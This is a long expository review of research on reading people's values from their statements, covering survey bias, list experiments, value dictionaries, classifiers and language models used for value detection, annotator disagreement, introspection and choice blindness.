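Shifted statements can still be fully informative. If everyone overstates their agreement by two points, readers can subtract two. Readers of recommendation letters do something similar when they treat faint praise as a warning. But if only some people overstate, readers cannot tell whether an 8 comes from someone who thinks 8 or from an anxious person who thinks 6. Braghieri calls this scrambling. He distinguishes it from pooling, where people with different opinions all give the same popular answer, as the villagers did at first.

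Readers often care about an opinion because of what it suggests about the writer's values. In *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2021), expressing an unpopular opinion makes others think worse of one's values, although they may attribute the opinion to factual beliefs instead. Someone who defends hen cages because she thinks hens suffer more in open barns therefore risks looking as if she doesn't care about hens. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but fears that honest advice will make her look biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

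### Braghieri's experiment

What people say can shift without losing information, so Braghieri measured both the shift and the loss of information. He surveyed students at two liberal Californian campuses, in Santa Barbara in 2019 and 2022 and in San Diego in 2023, and analysed 1,699 responses. The students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with various statements. Most of these were on topics such as Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and preferred pronouns, and the rest were placebos on uncontroversial subjects such as school uniforms.

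A random half of the students were told that the researchers would share only aggregate answers and that nobody would link their answers to their identity. The other half were told that about 200 fellow students would see individual answers, and that they did not need to give their names because the laboratory already had them. In San Diego, the screen also displayed each student's name. But Braghieri removed the names before sharing anything.

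Braghieri (2021) reported the first wave in a working paper of the same title. In that wave, answers in the public group were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students considered more acceptable on campus. The effect was smaller when he pooled all three waves. In the online appendix, he gives estimates of 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.07, depending on which of the eight sensitive statements common to all waves he leaves out. On the original scale, the shift ranged from 0.11 points for illegal immigration to 0.33 for racial microaggressions. Answers to the placebo statements hardly changed.

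*Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's summary of the research for Bocconi University, reports that independents and Republicans adjusted their answers more than Democrats did. In the first wave, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public. Someone who read only the public answers would have underestimated how much the students disagreed.

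Braghieri could not observe private opinions directly, so he measured lost information by comparing the students' answers with facts about them that should correlate with their opinions. In San Diego, these were whether they called themselves Democrats and whether they would give part of a possible prize to Athlete Ally, a charity that campaigns for transgender women to compete in women's sports.

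Suppose we pick one Democrat and one other student at random and use their answers to the sensitive questions to guess which is the Democrat. Braghieri's figures imply that we would be right about 82% of the time with private answers and 75% with public ones, compared with 50% by chance. The figures are 83% and 73% for telling donors from non-donors by their answers about transgender athletes. Answers to the placebo statements predicted party about equally badly in the private and public groups.

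Braghieri also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Orlando reports that public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones by this measure. A loss this large is compatible with an average shift of only a fraction of a point, because some students shifted their answers more than others. For the same reason, subtracting the same amount from every public answer would not recover any of the lost information. The percentages describe information about traits like party and donations, so the loss of information about the opinions themselves could be larger or smaller.

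Other students did not fully allow for the distortion. In the first version of the study, students who had seen the public answers predicted the average private answers fairly well, but most did not realise that whose answers shifted depended mainly on political ideology. As a result, they thought agreeing with certain statements in public revealed much more about a person's politics than it did. Orlando reports that in the published version, students tended to take public statements as authentic unless the researchers drew attention to social image.

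The private answers are a better guide than the public ones, but they may not be the whole truth. A student who is ashamed of an opinion may not admit it even on an anonymous form.

### Moral actors and selfish agents

Braghieri varied who would see the answers to the same questions, whereas Frimer, Schaefer and Oakes (2014), in *Moral Actor, Selfish Agent*, varied how they asked about people's motives. They had people score the importance of a list of values, then describe their goals in their own words. They argue that rating values brings out the self as "actor", concerned with how it looks, while describing goals brings out the self as "agent", concerned with getting things done.

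When people rated values, they presented themselves as caring for others roughly as much as for themselves. When the same people described their goals, they wrote mainly about benefits to themselves. The pattern appeared in both individualist and collectivist cultures. In a second study, the researchers asked other people to answer as a very altruistic or very selfish person would. Ordinary people's value ratings resembled those of the pretend altruists, and their written goals resembled those of the pretend egoists. In a third study, participants described the motives in their value ratings as more idealistic and those in their goals as more realistic.

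Researchers read both the ratings and the goals, so the audience was the same, and the difference between the two doesn't establish that the goals are what people really care about and the ratings are for show. The tasks also differ, because a person can rate every value on a list as important but has to choose which goals to write about. And a goal that looks self-interested may serve someone else. If the working father writes that he wants a promotion, a researcher may well count that as a goal for himself, even if he wants the money for his children's schooling. The studies do give good reason not to compare one man's list of values with another man's account of his plans, since the difference may come from the kind of text each wrote.

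### List experiments

Another way to reduce the pressure is to ask the question so that nobody can tell how any one person answered. In a list experiment, people say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) explains the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election.

A randomly chosen control group heard four items, such as whether politicians had put up posters nearby and whether they had discussed the campaign with a chief. A second group heard the same items plus "You received money from a party or politician." A third group heard the four items plus one saying they had voted for a party or politician because of such a payment. People answered only with the number of items that were true, so an interviewer who heard "two" could not know whether the extra item was one of them.

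Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the four ordinary items should apply equally often in each, so any difference between the averages comes from the extra item. Blair and colleagues' published counts give an average of 1.73 items for the control group, 1.93 for the second group and 1.96 for the third. The method therefore estimates that about 20% of people received money and 23% let it influence their vote. When interviewers asked directly, the share who admitted receiving money was close to the list estimate, but the share who admitted that it had influenced their vote was far below it. The Kenyans seem to have been more embarrassed about being influenced by the money than about receiving it.

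The share of people swayed by money cannot exceed the share who received it, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which easily explains the discrepancy. List experiments are imprecise because only some respondents hear the sensitive item and the other items add noise to their answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, the direct question gives the more accurate estimate unless its bias exceeds 5.6 percentage points, according to the article's *Errata*.

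The method also does not hide every answer. Twelve people in the second group said that all five items applied to them, which revealed that they had taken money. A list experiment cannot correct for things respondents won't admit to themselves, since they still know their own answers.

### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues collected as many list experiments as they could find from 1984 to the end of 2017. They analysed 264 of them, all on topics where the original researchers expected people to misreport. For each one, they subtracted the list estimate from the direct estimate, so a positive number means that people claimed something more often when asked directly than in the list experiment.

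| Topic | Expected direction | Average difference, in percentage points | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Overstated | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
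| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| All topics expected to be understated | Understated | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics expected to be overstated | Overstated | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

People hide their views when the stakes are high, as under an authoritarian government. But Blair and colleagues were "frankly quite surprised" by how little bias they found in answers about prejudice, which counts against the common belief that people generally conceal socially unacceptable opinions. If anything, people admitted to slightly more racial prejudice when asked directly than when asked indirectly, although that difference could easily be chance.

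These results don't prove that the bias is zero. Blair and colleagues had no independent record of the truth for most topics, and small biases are hard to detect with such a noisy method. On their cautious reading, the evidence rules out average biases as large as 10 or 15 points in most cases. Individual settings can differ widely from the average, and researchers may have left failed list experiments unpublished.

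Many statements can also be misleading even when the average bias is small. Some people hide a racist opinion while others, in different company, exaggerate theirs, and the two errors can cancel out in a survey, but not for someone reading a single letter. Similarly, the average answers of Braghieri's students moved only a little, while their individual answers became noticeably less informative.

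Surveys also differ from most of the texts that people write. A respondent usually speaks to one stranger who promises confidentiality, while a columnist signs her name and her employer can read what she wrote. Blair and colleagues propose that a topic produces bias only if the respondent has someone in mind, believes that this person can at least partly work out the answer and prefers a particular one, and expects some bad consequence, from embarrassment to prison, for not giving it.

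The same conditions can help a reader judge a text. A signed letter about the hunt to a village newsletter meets all four if the neighbours feel strongly about the subject. An anonymous letter fails the second, unless everyone recognises the writer's style. A diary may meet the second condition despite being private, because the diarist may be writing with a future biographer in mind or may want to think well of himself, and Blair and colleagues count the self as a possible audience.

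### Promises and praise

More private statements often reveal more about a writer's values, but a public statement can bind its author in a way that a private one does not. Suppose the working father writes in his firm's newsletter that he goes home at five every Thursday to cook for his children. His colleagues will notice if he is still at his desk at six. A man who put his career first would have a reason not to write this, because he would lose either his Thursday evenings at work or his reputation for honesty. He could write the same sentence in a private notebook without risking either, so in this case the public version may have the higher likelihood ratio.

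A public statement binds its writer only if readers can check it and would object if it were false. "My family comes first" is too vague for anyone to catch the writer breaking it. A binding statement may also change what the writer does without changing what he values. A man who tells his colleagues that he goes home to his family every Thursday might do so only because they are watching. His conduct would then match his words even though he would rather be at work.

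Even a statement made purely to please its readers is evidence about those readers. If a politician who has no interest in animals mentions his rescue dog in every leaflet, he presumably thinks voters like people who care about animals. He has strong reasons to get this right, so a historian could learn something about the voters from many such leaflets.

This evidence is indirect, because writers can be wrong about their audience. The villagers' ten signatures in favour of the hunt show what each householder expected the others to approve of, but most of the others privately disapproved. Braghieri describes a similar real case from research by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, who found that young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. When the researchers told a random selection of them the true level of support, married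 men became more willing to let their wives join the labour force. He also cites Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, who found that Donald Trump's rise and victory in 2016 made people more willing to express anti-immigration views publicly. They suggest the election result showed people how many others already shared those views.

The gap between public and private opinion can close over time. In Golman's model, social norms can change what people privately believe as well as what they say. A villager who has signed in favour of the hunt for twenty years, and has heard no objections from his neighbours, may come to support it. His signature would then be sincere, even though he first signed to keep the peace.

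## Reading values out of opinions and arguments

After accounting for a text's audience, a reader still has to decide which values the text expresses. Researchers do this by assigning passages to value categories, which they call coding. They coded texts by hand for decades before using programs, and most of these programs perform an easier task than the human coders did.

### Counting by hand

A well-known early example is in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. He counted favourable and unfavourable mentions of "freedom", "equality" and other values in samples of political writing by socialists, Hitler, Lenin and the American conservative Barry Goldwater, and used the counts to rank the values in each sample. Freedom and equality both ranked high for the socialists and low for Hitler. Freedom ranked far above equality in Goldwater's writing and far below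 it in Lenin's.

Counting the values in a text involves judging separately whether the writer mentions a value, whether they endorse it, and how they rank it against others. Suppose a man writes to his local newspaper, "I love animals, but we can't let a few newts hold up five thousand homes." He mentions animal welfare and endorses it by saying he loves animals, but he ranks it below housing, at least in this case. Other sentences allow fewer of these judgements or lead to different ones.

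| Sentence | Mentions animal welfare? | Endorses it? | Ranks it against a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council claims to love animals" | Yes | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |
| "I value animals" | Yes | Yes | Doesn't say |
| "I love animals, but we can't let a few newts hold up five thousand homes" | Yes | Yes | Below new homes |
| "I value animals more than economic growth" | Yes | Yes | Above growth |

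Even the last sentence covers only one rival, and its writer may still put her children's safety ahead of both.

Rokeach counted favourable and unfavourable mentions of each value separately to judge whether a writer endorsed it, then compared the totals to judge which values the writer put first. The comparison assumes that writers mention a value more often if it matters more to them. That is often reasonable, but a campaigner for equality may care about freedom and still say little about it because nobody is threatening it.

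### The Personal Values Dictionary

Hand coding is too slow for large collections of text. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, by Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, describes a list of 1,068 English words that a program can count in any text. An earlier list by other researchers had only three words for each of Schwartz's ten values.

The researchers took candidate words from a published map of value terms, from Schwartz's questionnaires and from the 20,000 most common words on the web. At least two experts assigned each word to one of Schwartz's ten values or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. The researchers then kept a word only if it tended to occur alongside other words for the same value in at least two of four collections of text: fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays.

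The program scores a text for each value by taking the percentage of words that belong to that value and subtracting the percentage that belong to any value. Suppose a 1,000-word letter contains 12 benevolence words, 6 achievement words and 40 value words in all. It scores 1.2 − 4.0 = −2.8 for benevolence and 0.6 − 4.0 = −3.4 for achievement, so benevolence ranks higher.

The program counts both "safe" and "dangerous" as references to security, because Ponizovskiy and colleagues assume that people who care more about security use both words more often. The method therefore infers how much a writer prioritizes a value from how often he mentions it, without checking whether he endorses it. It would give the letter about newts the same score if the writer had used the same words to argue for saving the newts and cancelling the homes.

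Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared the scores with the writers' own answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. In essays where people described their values and their past week, seven of the ten correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.12 for stimulation to 0.31 for tradition. In Facebook posts, six were significant, ranging from 0.10 to 0.16. Even at 0.31, word use accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers.

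For power, security and conformity, the correlations were indistinguishable from zero in both collections. People who used more power words in their essays did not rate power as more important, but they rated self-direction and universalism higher. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people disapprove of those who openly value power, so writing about it is a sign of independence. People who care about equality may also write about power to complain about it.

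If complaints are the problem, one could try to detect them. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted the essay scores for words such as "not" and "very", the average correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.14, although it rose slightly for the three weakest values. The test was preliminary, and people can disapprove of something without using the word "not".

Words also change meaning with their context. The dictionary lists "act" under self-direction, which would distort a study of plays, and "service" would need similar care in obituaries, where it often means a funeral. Even a word with its usual meaning can serve an unexpected value, which a reader could notice but a word count can't detect. Republican Party manifestos from 1960 to 2016 contained more self-direction words than Democratic ones, although some surveys associate self-direction with the political left. Ponizovskiy and colleagues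 suggest that Republicans may use "freedom" and "liberty" to defend existing arrangements, for instance on gun ownership, in which case the words serve tradition.

### Classifiers and the ValueEval competitions

A classifier can take the rest of the sentence into account. People first label many texts, and a program adjusts its internal settings until its labels resemble theirs. Researchers then test it on new texts. Much of the work on values centres on ValueEval, a competition in which teams tried to predict the same human labels.

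In 2023 the texts were arguments, and the task was to identify which of 20 value categories lay behind each one. Webis' *ValueEval'23 Demo* offers a version of the winning system, which combines three language models. A user types in an argument and gets back a list of categories.

The 2024 competition used about 3,000 longer texts, mostly news articles and political manifestos. According to Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), annotators marked which of Schwartz's 19 values each sentence referred to. They also marked whether the sentence attained the value (presented it as something that is or should be fulfilled) or constrained it (presented it as thwarted).

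This distinction is easy to confuse with endorsement. "The council has scrapped the safety inspections, and good riddance" and "Burglaries doubled last year" both constrain security, though the first writer is delighted and the second is presumably worried. Both sentences get the same label because it describes what happens to the value in the sentence.

The competition measured success by the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and is 1 for a perfect program. Suppose annotators label 100 sentences with tradition, and a program labels 80, of which 45 are among the annotators' 100. The F1 score is twice the number of matches divided by the annotators' and the program's labels combined, or 90 / 180 = 0.5.

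The best entry in 2024 averaged 0.39 across the 19 values. The organisers' comparison model, a standard language model, scored 0.24, and random guessing scored 0.06. Deciding whether a value was attained or constrained was much easier. The best score was 0.83, but the comparison model reached 0.81.

### What language models add

Modern language models can attempt the task from written instructions, without training on labelled examples. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, compared the two approaches on the 2024 data in English. They trained two versions of a small model, DeBERTa, on the labelled sentences. They also gave three far larger models only a prompt with a one-line definition of each value. Some tests added two short passages of guidance, which a search program picked from a collection of 58 for their similarity to the input text. The table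 gives the average F1 scores.

| Model | Parameters | Sentence alone | Full document | Best score with added guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base, trained | 184 million | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large, trained | 435 million | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma, prompted | 12 billion | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.219 |
| Qwen, prompted | 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.241 |
| Mistral, prompted | 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.241 |

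Including the whole document helped the trained models and slightly hurt the prompted ones. However, one trained model, the larger DeBERTa, did worse with two sentences of context on either side than with none. The guidance helped every model, but Gemma improved reliably only with passages chosen for the sentence. The smaller DeBERTa improved almost as much with random passages, probably because it had learned the definitions during training.

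Model size made little difference here, but the study can't rule out that it matters, since each prompted model came from a different developer and none was given labelled examples. Yeste and Rosso describe their scores as a lower bound, and newer models may do better.

The averages hide large differences between values. For each value, the next table gives the score of the best overall entry in 2024 and the highest score from any of Yeste and Rosso's systems.

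| Value | Best entry, 2024 | Yeste and Rosso, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Conformity: rules | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Security: societal | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Universalism: concern for all people | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Tradition | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 0.24 | 0.13 |
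| Self-direction: thought | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Humility | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Programs do best on nature, perhaps because people who write about it usually name rivers, forests or pollution. Humility is rare, with only 30 examples in Yeste and Rosso's test set, but rarity does not fully explain the differences in scores. Tolerance and freedom of thought each had 171 examples, yet programs scored much higher on tolerance.

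Context can correct DeBERTa's labels or introduce errors, as two sentences from one news article show. In the first, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to maintain its living standards. DeBERTa labelled this as caring for people close to oneself, but with the full document and added guidance about security, it switched to the annotators' label, societal security. In the second, a commissioner conceded that the authorities should handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa gave the annotators' label, conformity to rules, but with the same guidance it added societal security.

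### Whose value is it?

A news report or opinion piece usually reflects several people's values. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the values that a particular person or organisation in a story acted on or against. Its dataset covers 2,865 English articles and 54 values. The F1 scores below pool all the labels, so common values count for more than they do in the averages above.

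Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.47, among the models that received only a prompt, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.46. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, scored 0.13 from a prompt and 0.55 after training on labelled examples. But people settled only about 9% of the labels in the collection. Language models proposed and checked the rest, so a high score partly reflects agreement with other language models. People who inspected a sample of the value labels for Wang and colleagues judged about 84% of them correct.

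An older system, described in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to measuring endorsement. It includes a model trained to classify whether a text resonates with a statement, contradicts it or is neutral. Such a model should classify the letter about newts as resonating with the statement "Animals matter". The trained model scored 0.97 on a test set of value statements, and 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets. A second model lists the claims in a text and labels each as belonging to the author or to someone the author mentions.

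Friedman and colleagues applied the method to interviews in which mothers in India explained why a woman might feed a newborn colostrum (the first breast milk) or cow's milk. The texts in favour of cow's milk resonated with the claim that colostrum is dirty. But a mother who explains why some women believe this may not believe it herself, and a model could easily miss the difference if she did not state it explicitly.

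None of these systems labels which value takes priority. A classifier that found both nature and societal security in the letter about newts would only list them, although the writer's point was that one should give way to the other. A researcher could instead ask a model whether the letter resonates with the statement "New homes matter more than newts", but this works only if the researcher already knows which competing values to ask about.

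### Why annotators disagree

Programs learn from human labels, but people often label the same text differently. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, asked five people to label 50 comments from a Dutch survey about energy policy. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.51 for a comment's topic but only 0.01 for the values it expressed.

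Agreement was much higher in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), where two annotators chose the same main value for 62.4% of 1,000 Russian texts, a kappa of 0.58. They had to choose exactly one of ten values, whereas the Dutch comments could have several out of 20. The sample also included only texts for which two language models had chosen the same main value, which probably excluded the most ambiguous ones. For 95% of the texts, at least one annotator chose the models' value, so when the annotators disagreed with each other, one of them usually agreed with the models.

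Researchers disagree about how to handle differences between annotators' labels. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) attributes them to some annotators being less reliable than others, and estimates a single underlying label for each text by giving more weight to the reliable ones. (This study and the next two concern moral language more generally and do not use Schwartz's values.) Some disagreement looks like error. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), people judged whether each of 150 passages was moralising, and those who knew the project's definitions well agreed with one another most.

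Other disagreement between annotators follows a pattern. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a program predicts moral labels better if it models each annotator separately. Annotators agreed less about authority than about fairness, and the gain was nearly three times as large for authority. When Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave a language model examples of how one person had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of ten comments, its average F1 score for predicting that person's value labels rose from 0.22 to about 0.35. Random slips would not be predictable like this. Their evidence is thin, though, because the study had only five annotators and 50 comments, and the examples may have helped partly by telling the model more about the comments.

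A predictable difference between annotators can still be a mistake. An annotator who misunderstands "face", the value of protecting one's public image, will mislabel it consistently, and a program could learn to predict those errors. Training annotators should remove that kind of disagreement but keep the kind that arises between careful readers. For example, one careful reader of "we can't let a few newts hold up five thousand homes" sees concern for families who need somewhere to live, while another sees a desire for economic growth. The sentence supports both readings, and only more information about the writer would settle which is right.

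### Agreement with readers and knowledge of the writer

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any program can score. If two annotators choose the same value 62% of the time, a program that copies the first one perfectly will match the second only 62% of the time. The annotators saw only the texts, so even a program that matched every annotator would reveal no more about the writers than the annotators inferred from those texts.

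A letter defending hen cages, for instance, might come from someone who cares about hens or from an industry spokesman with no view of his own. Annotators would label both letters the same way, and a program that matched their labels would get a perfect score.

Friedman and colleagues' score of 0.97 measures how well a program's labels match readers' labels, while the dictionary's correlation of 0.31 measures how well a program's output matches what the writers reported about themselves in a questionnaire. The higher score is therefore not better in any useful sense. Ponizovskiy and colleagues used the harder test, although a questionnaire answer is also only a statement.

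They also tested how well the dictionary recovers a person's ranking of the ten values. Most people rank the values in broadly similar ways, so a program can seem accurate by giving everyone the average ranking. After the researchers removed this shared part, the dictionary's ranking correlated with the person's own at 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. In another study they cite, the equivalent correlation was 0.66 when people described the values of someone they knew well.

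The strength of a label as evidence about a writer depends on its likelihood ratio. Researchers cannot estimate this ratio from the ValueEval data because the data do not record what the writers valued. Yeste and Rosso discourage using their classifiers to profile individuals, and Friedman and colleagues warn against attributing the values their system finds in a text to its author.

Values may be easier to infer for groups than for individuals. Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that even weak correlations can give solid estimates of the difference between two groups if there is enough text, because individual quirks average out. But averaging does not remove a distortion that a whole group shares. If everyone in a profession values power but avoids writing about it, their letters will be misleading no matter how many are analyzed.

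## What people can report about their own values

When word counts were tested against Schwartz's questionnaire, people's answers were the standard of comparison. This assumes that people know what they value. Social desirability bias can distort their answers, and even sincere answers are limited to what people know about their own values.

### Asking people to write about their values

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of asking people about their values. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In random order, each person wrote for at least six minutes about the most important values that guide their life, wrote for at least six minutes about everything they had done in the past week, and rated the importance of the 57 items in Schwartz's questionnaire.

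To find themes in the essays, the researchers used a program that discards rare words and grammatical words such as "the", and finds words that tend to occur in the same essays. People who wrote "God" also tended to write "church" and "Bible", so these words form a theme, which the researchers labelled faith. They found 16 themes in the values essays, including empathy, honesty and work, and 27 in the accounts of the week, including chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score for a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it.

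Scores from the essays and the questionnaire agreed only weakly, which suggests that the two didn't measure the same thing. The relationships were still in sensible directions. For example, people who wrote more about religion rated tradition higher and self-direction lower, and people who wrote more about honesty rated benevolence slightly higher.

Boyd and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with "Participant Z", who wrote about treating people morally, working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. They argue that Z's essay scores show strong values while the questionnaire scores do not. For example, work words made up 4.76% of Z's essay, compared with an average of 1.10%. But the essay has 84 words, so 4.76% is four words. These appear to be "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", neither of them about work (one is in "hoping for the best"). The questionnaire was also more informative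 than Boyd and colleagues suggest, because Z's score for power was far below the scores for all the other values.

Boyd and colleagues then checked which measure better predicted what people wrote about their week. They counted any correlation that explained at least 1% of the variation (about 0.1 or stronger). By this standard, the questionnaire predicted 6 of the 27 behaviour themes and the values essays predicted 14. The researchers conclude that simply asking people what matters to them is more informative than a questionnaire.

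The comparison favours the essays in two ways. They supplied 16 themes that might correlate with each behaviour, while the questionnaire supplied ten values. More importantly, the participants also described their own behaviour in writing. A parent who likes writing about her children will probably mention them in both essays, and the word "child" belongs to a theme in each. Nobody observed the participants' behaviour that week, so an evening of shouting at the children would go unrecorded if the parent forgot it or preferred not to mention it. Their answers to set questions about recent behaviour matched the essays well, but those were self-reports too.

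Boyd and colleagues next applied their 16 value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. They also found 30 new themes in these updates, such as sports, swearing and the game FarmVille, and removed from them any word that belonged to a value theme. The value themes again correlated with far more of the new themes than the questionnaire did, which 1,260 people had completed. However, the value themes and the new themes were now measured in the same posts, so their correlations may show little more than which topics the same people tend to write about. Some of the new themes, such as severe weather, are also hardly behaviours.

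### Values in ordinary comments

In *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) instead treated questionnaire answers as correct and tested how well they could recover them from ordinary writing. They studied 799 Reddit users, who had written an average of about 20,000 words each, and counted words in more than 60 ready-made categories. Because the short questionnaire had only two or three questions per value, they combined Schwartz's ten values into five groups.

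People who gave high ratings to self-transcendence used "we" and words expressing worry more often. Those who gave high ratings to openness to change swore more and wrote less about family. These tendencies were slight, and no single word category had a correlation above 0.19 with any group of values. Formulas that combined the categories explained 14 to 18% of the variation in people's scores.

Chen and colleagues also trained programs to tell users in the top half for a group of values from users in the bottom half, and tested the programs on people left out of the training. Given one user from each half, the best programs identified the one from the top half 56 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

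The Reddit users were discussing games, politics and fitness, so this poor result doesn't mean that people describe their values badly when asked. If Boyd and colleagues are right that the questionnaire misses much of what people value, some of the programs' apparent errors may come from the questionnaire. Neither team had an independent record of how people behaved, so neither could tell whether an essay or a questionnaire reflects a person's values more accurately.

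### Knowing what one values and knowing why one acts

Boyd and colleagues asked people which values "guide" their lives. To answer, a person has to know both what they consider important and whether it affects what they do. People may know the first much better than the second.

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. Position also affected people's choices in a study of nightgowns with 378 participants.

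Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women judged a job applicant from her file. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other women, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would influence someone.

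For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the details' actual effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31. The readers and outsiders gave similar answers for every judgement, whether the answers were right or wrong, so the readers seemed to know no more about their own reasons than the outsiders did.

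Critics objected to the statistics behind these results, and a reanalysis of the job applicant experiment found evidence that people did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the results are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in general.

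Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than any observer about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. If a father who works seventy hours a week writes "I do it all for my children", he is better placed than his readers to know that he loves his family, but may be no better placed to know whether he works those hours because of them. He may sincerely be giving the explanation that anyone would give for a father's long hours.

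People can also be wrong about what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, report that their replication and their examination of the literature raise substantial concerns about this type of experiment, so its results need support from other methods.

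### Choice blindness

One way to test what people can report about their own values is to change their answers without telling them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about topical issues in Sweden, such as government surveillance of email.

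Participants rated statements on a form attached to a clipboard. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new version of the statements, some with the opposite meaning. Someone who had given an 8 to the claim that large-scale state surveillance ought to be forbidden now saw an 8 beside the claim that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

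Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three people who did not know the original ratings then read transcripts of the explanations and agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice is called choice blindness.

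The participants were not simply indifferent, since the reversals they accepted moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. They noticed reversals of extreme answers more often, but still missed about a third of the reversals of 1s and 9s. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice reversals than anyone else.

An opinion on surveillance is different from a value, because someone who cares about both privacy and safety could argue for either side without changing how much they care about each. But some participants had rated a statement that directly ranks two values, that protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare. Hall and colleagues found no difference in how often people corrected each statement, so the rankings of values seem to have been no more secure than the other opinions.

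Later experiments, many by overlapping teams, have reproduced the effect with varying success. People corrected half of the reversals in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), and 58% in *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm*, by Strandberg, Hall and colleagues. In the second study, the extremity of an opinion, but not people's commitment to it, predicted whether they would correct its reversal.

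In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected only 12% of reversals of their answers in one experiment and 41% in another. The experiments differed in several ways, but one proposed explanation is that the first used a magic trick with a paper form. Paper forms don't normally change, so people may have concluded that the answers in front of them were their own. The second used a less magical procedure, and people found it easier to believe that something had gone wrong.

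### Whether people notice and say nothing

Some participants may notice a switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and in 8 of 30 trials showed them the one they had rejected. People objected to 56% of the switches. When the researchers afterwards revealed the switches and asked which trials had been affected, people identified more than four fifths of the switches they had not objected to, and rarely picked trials without a switch. Their pupils had also widened at the switched photographs, even when they did not object. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others that the switches were part of the experiment.

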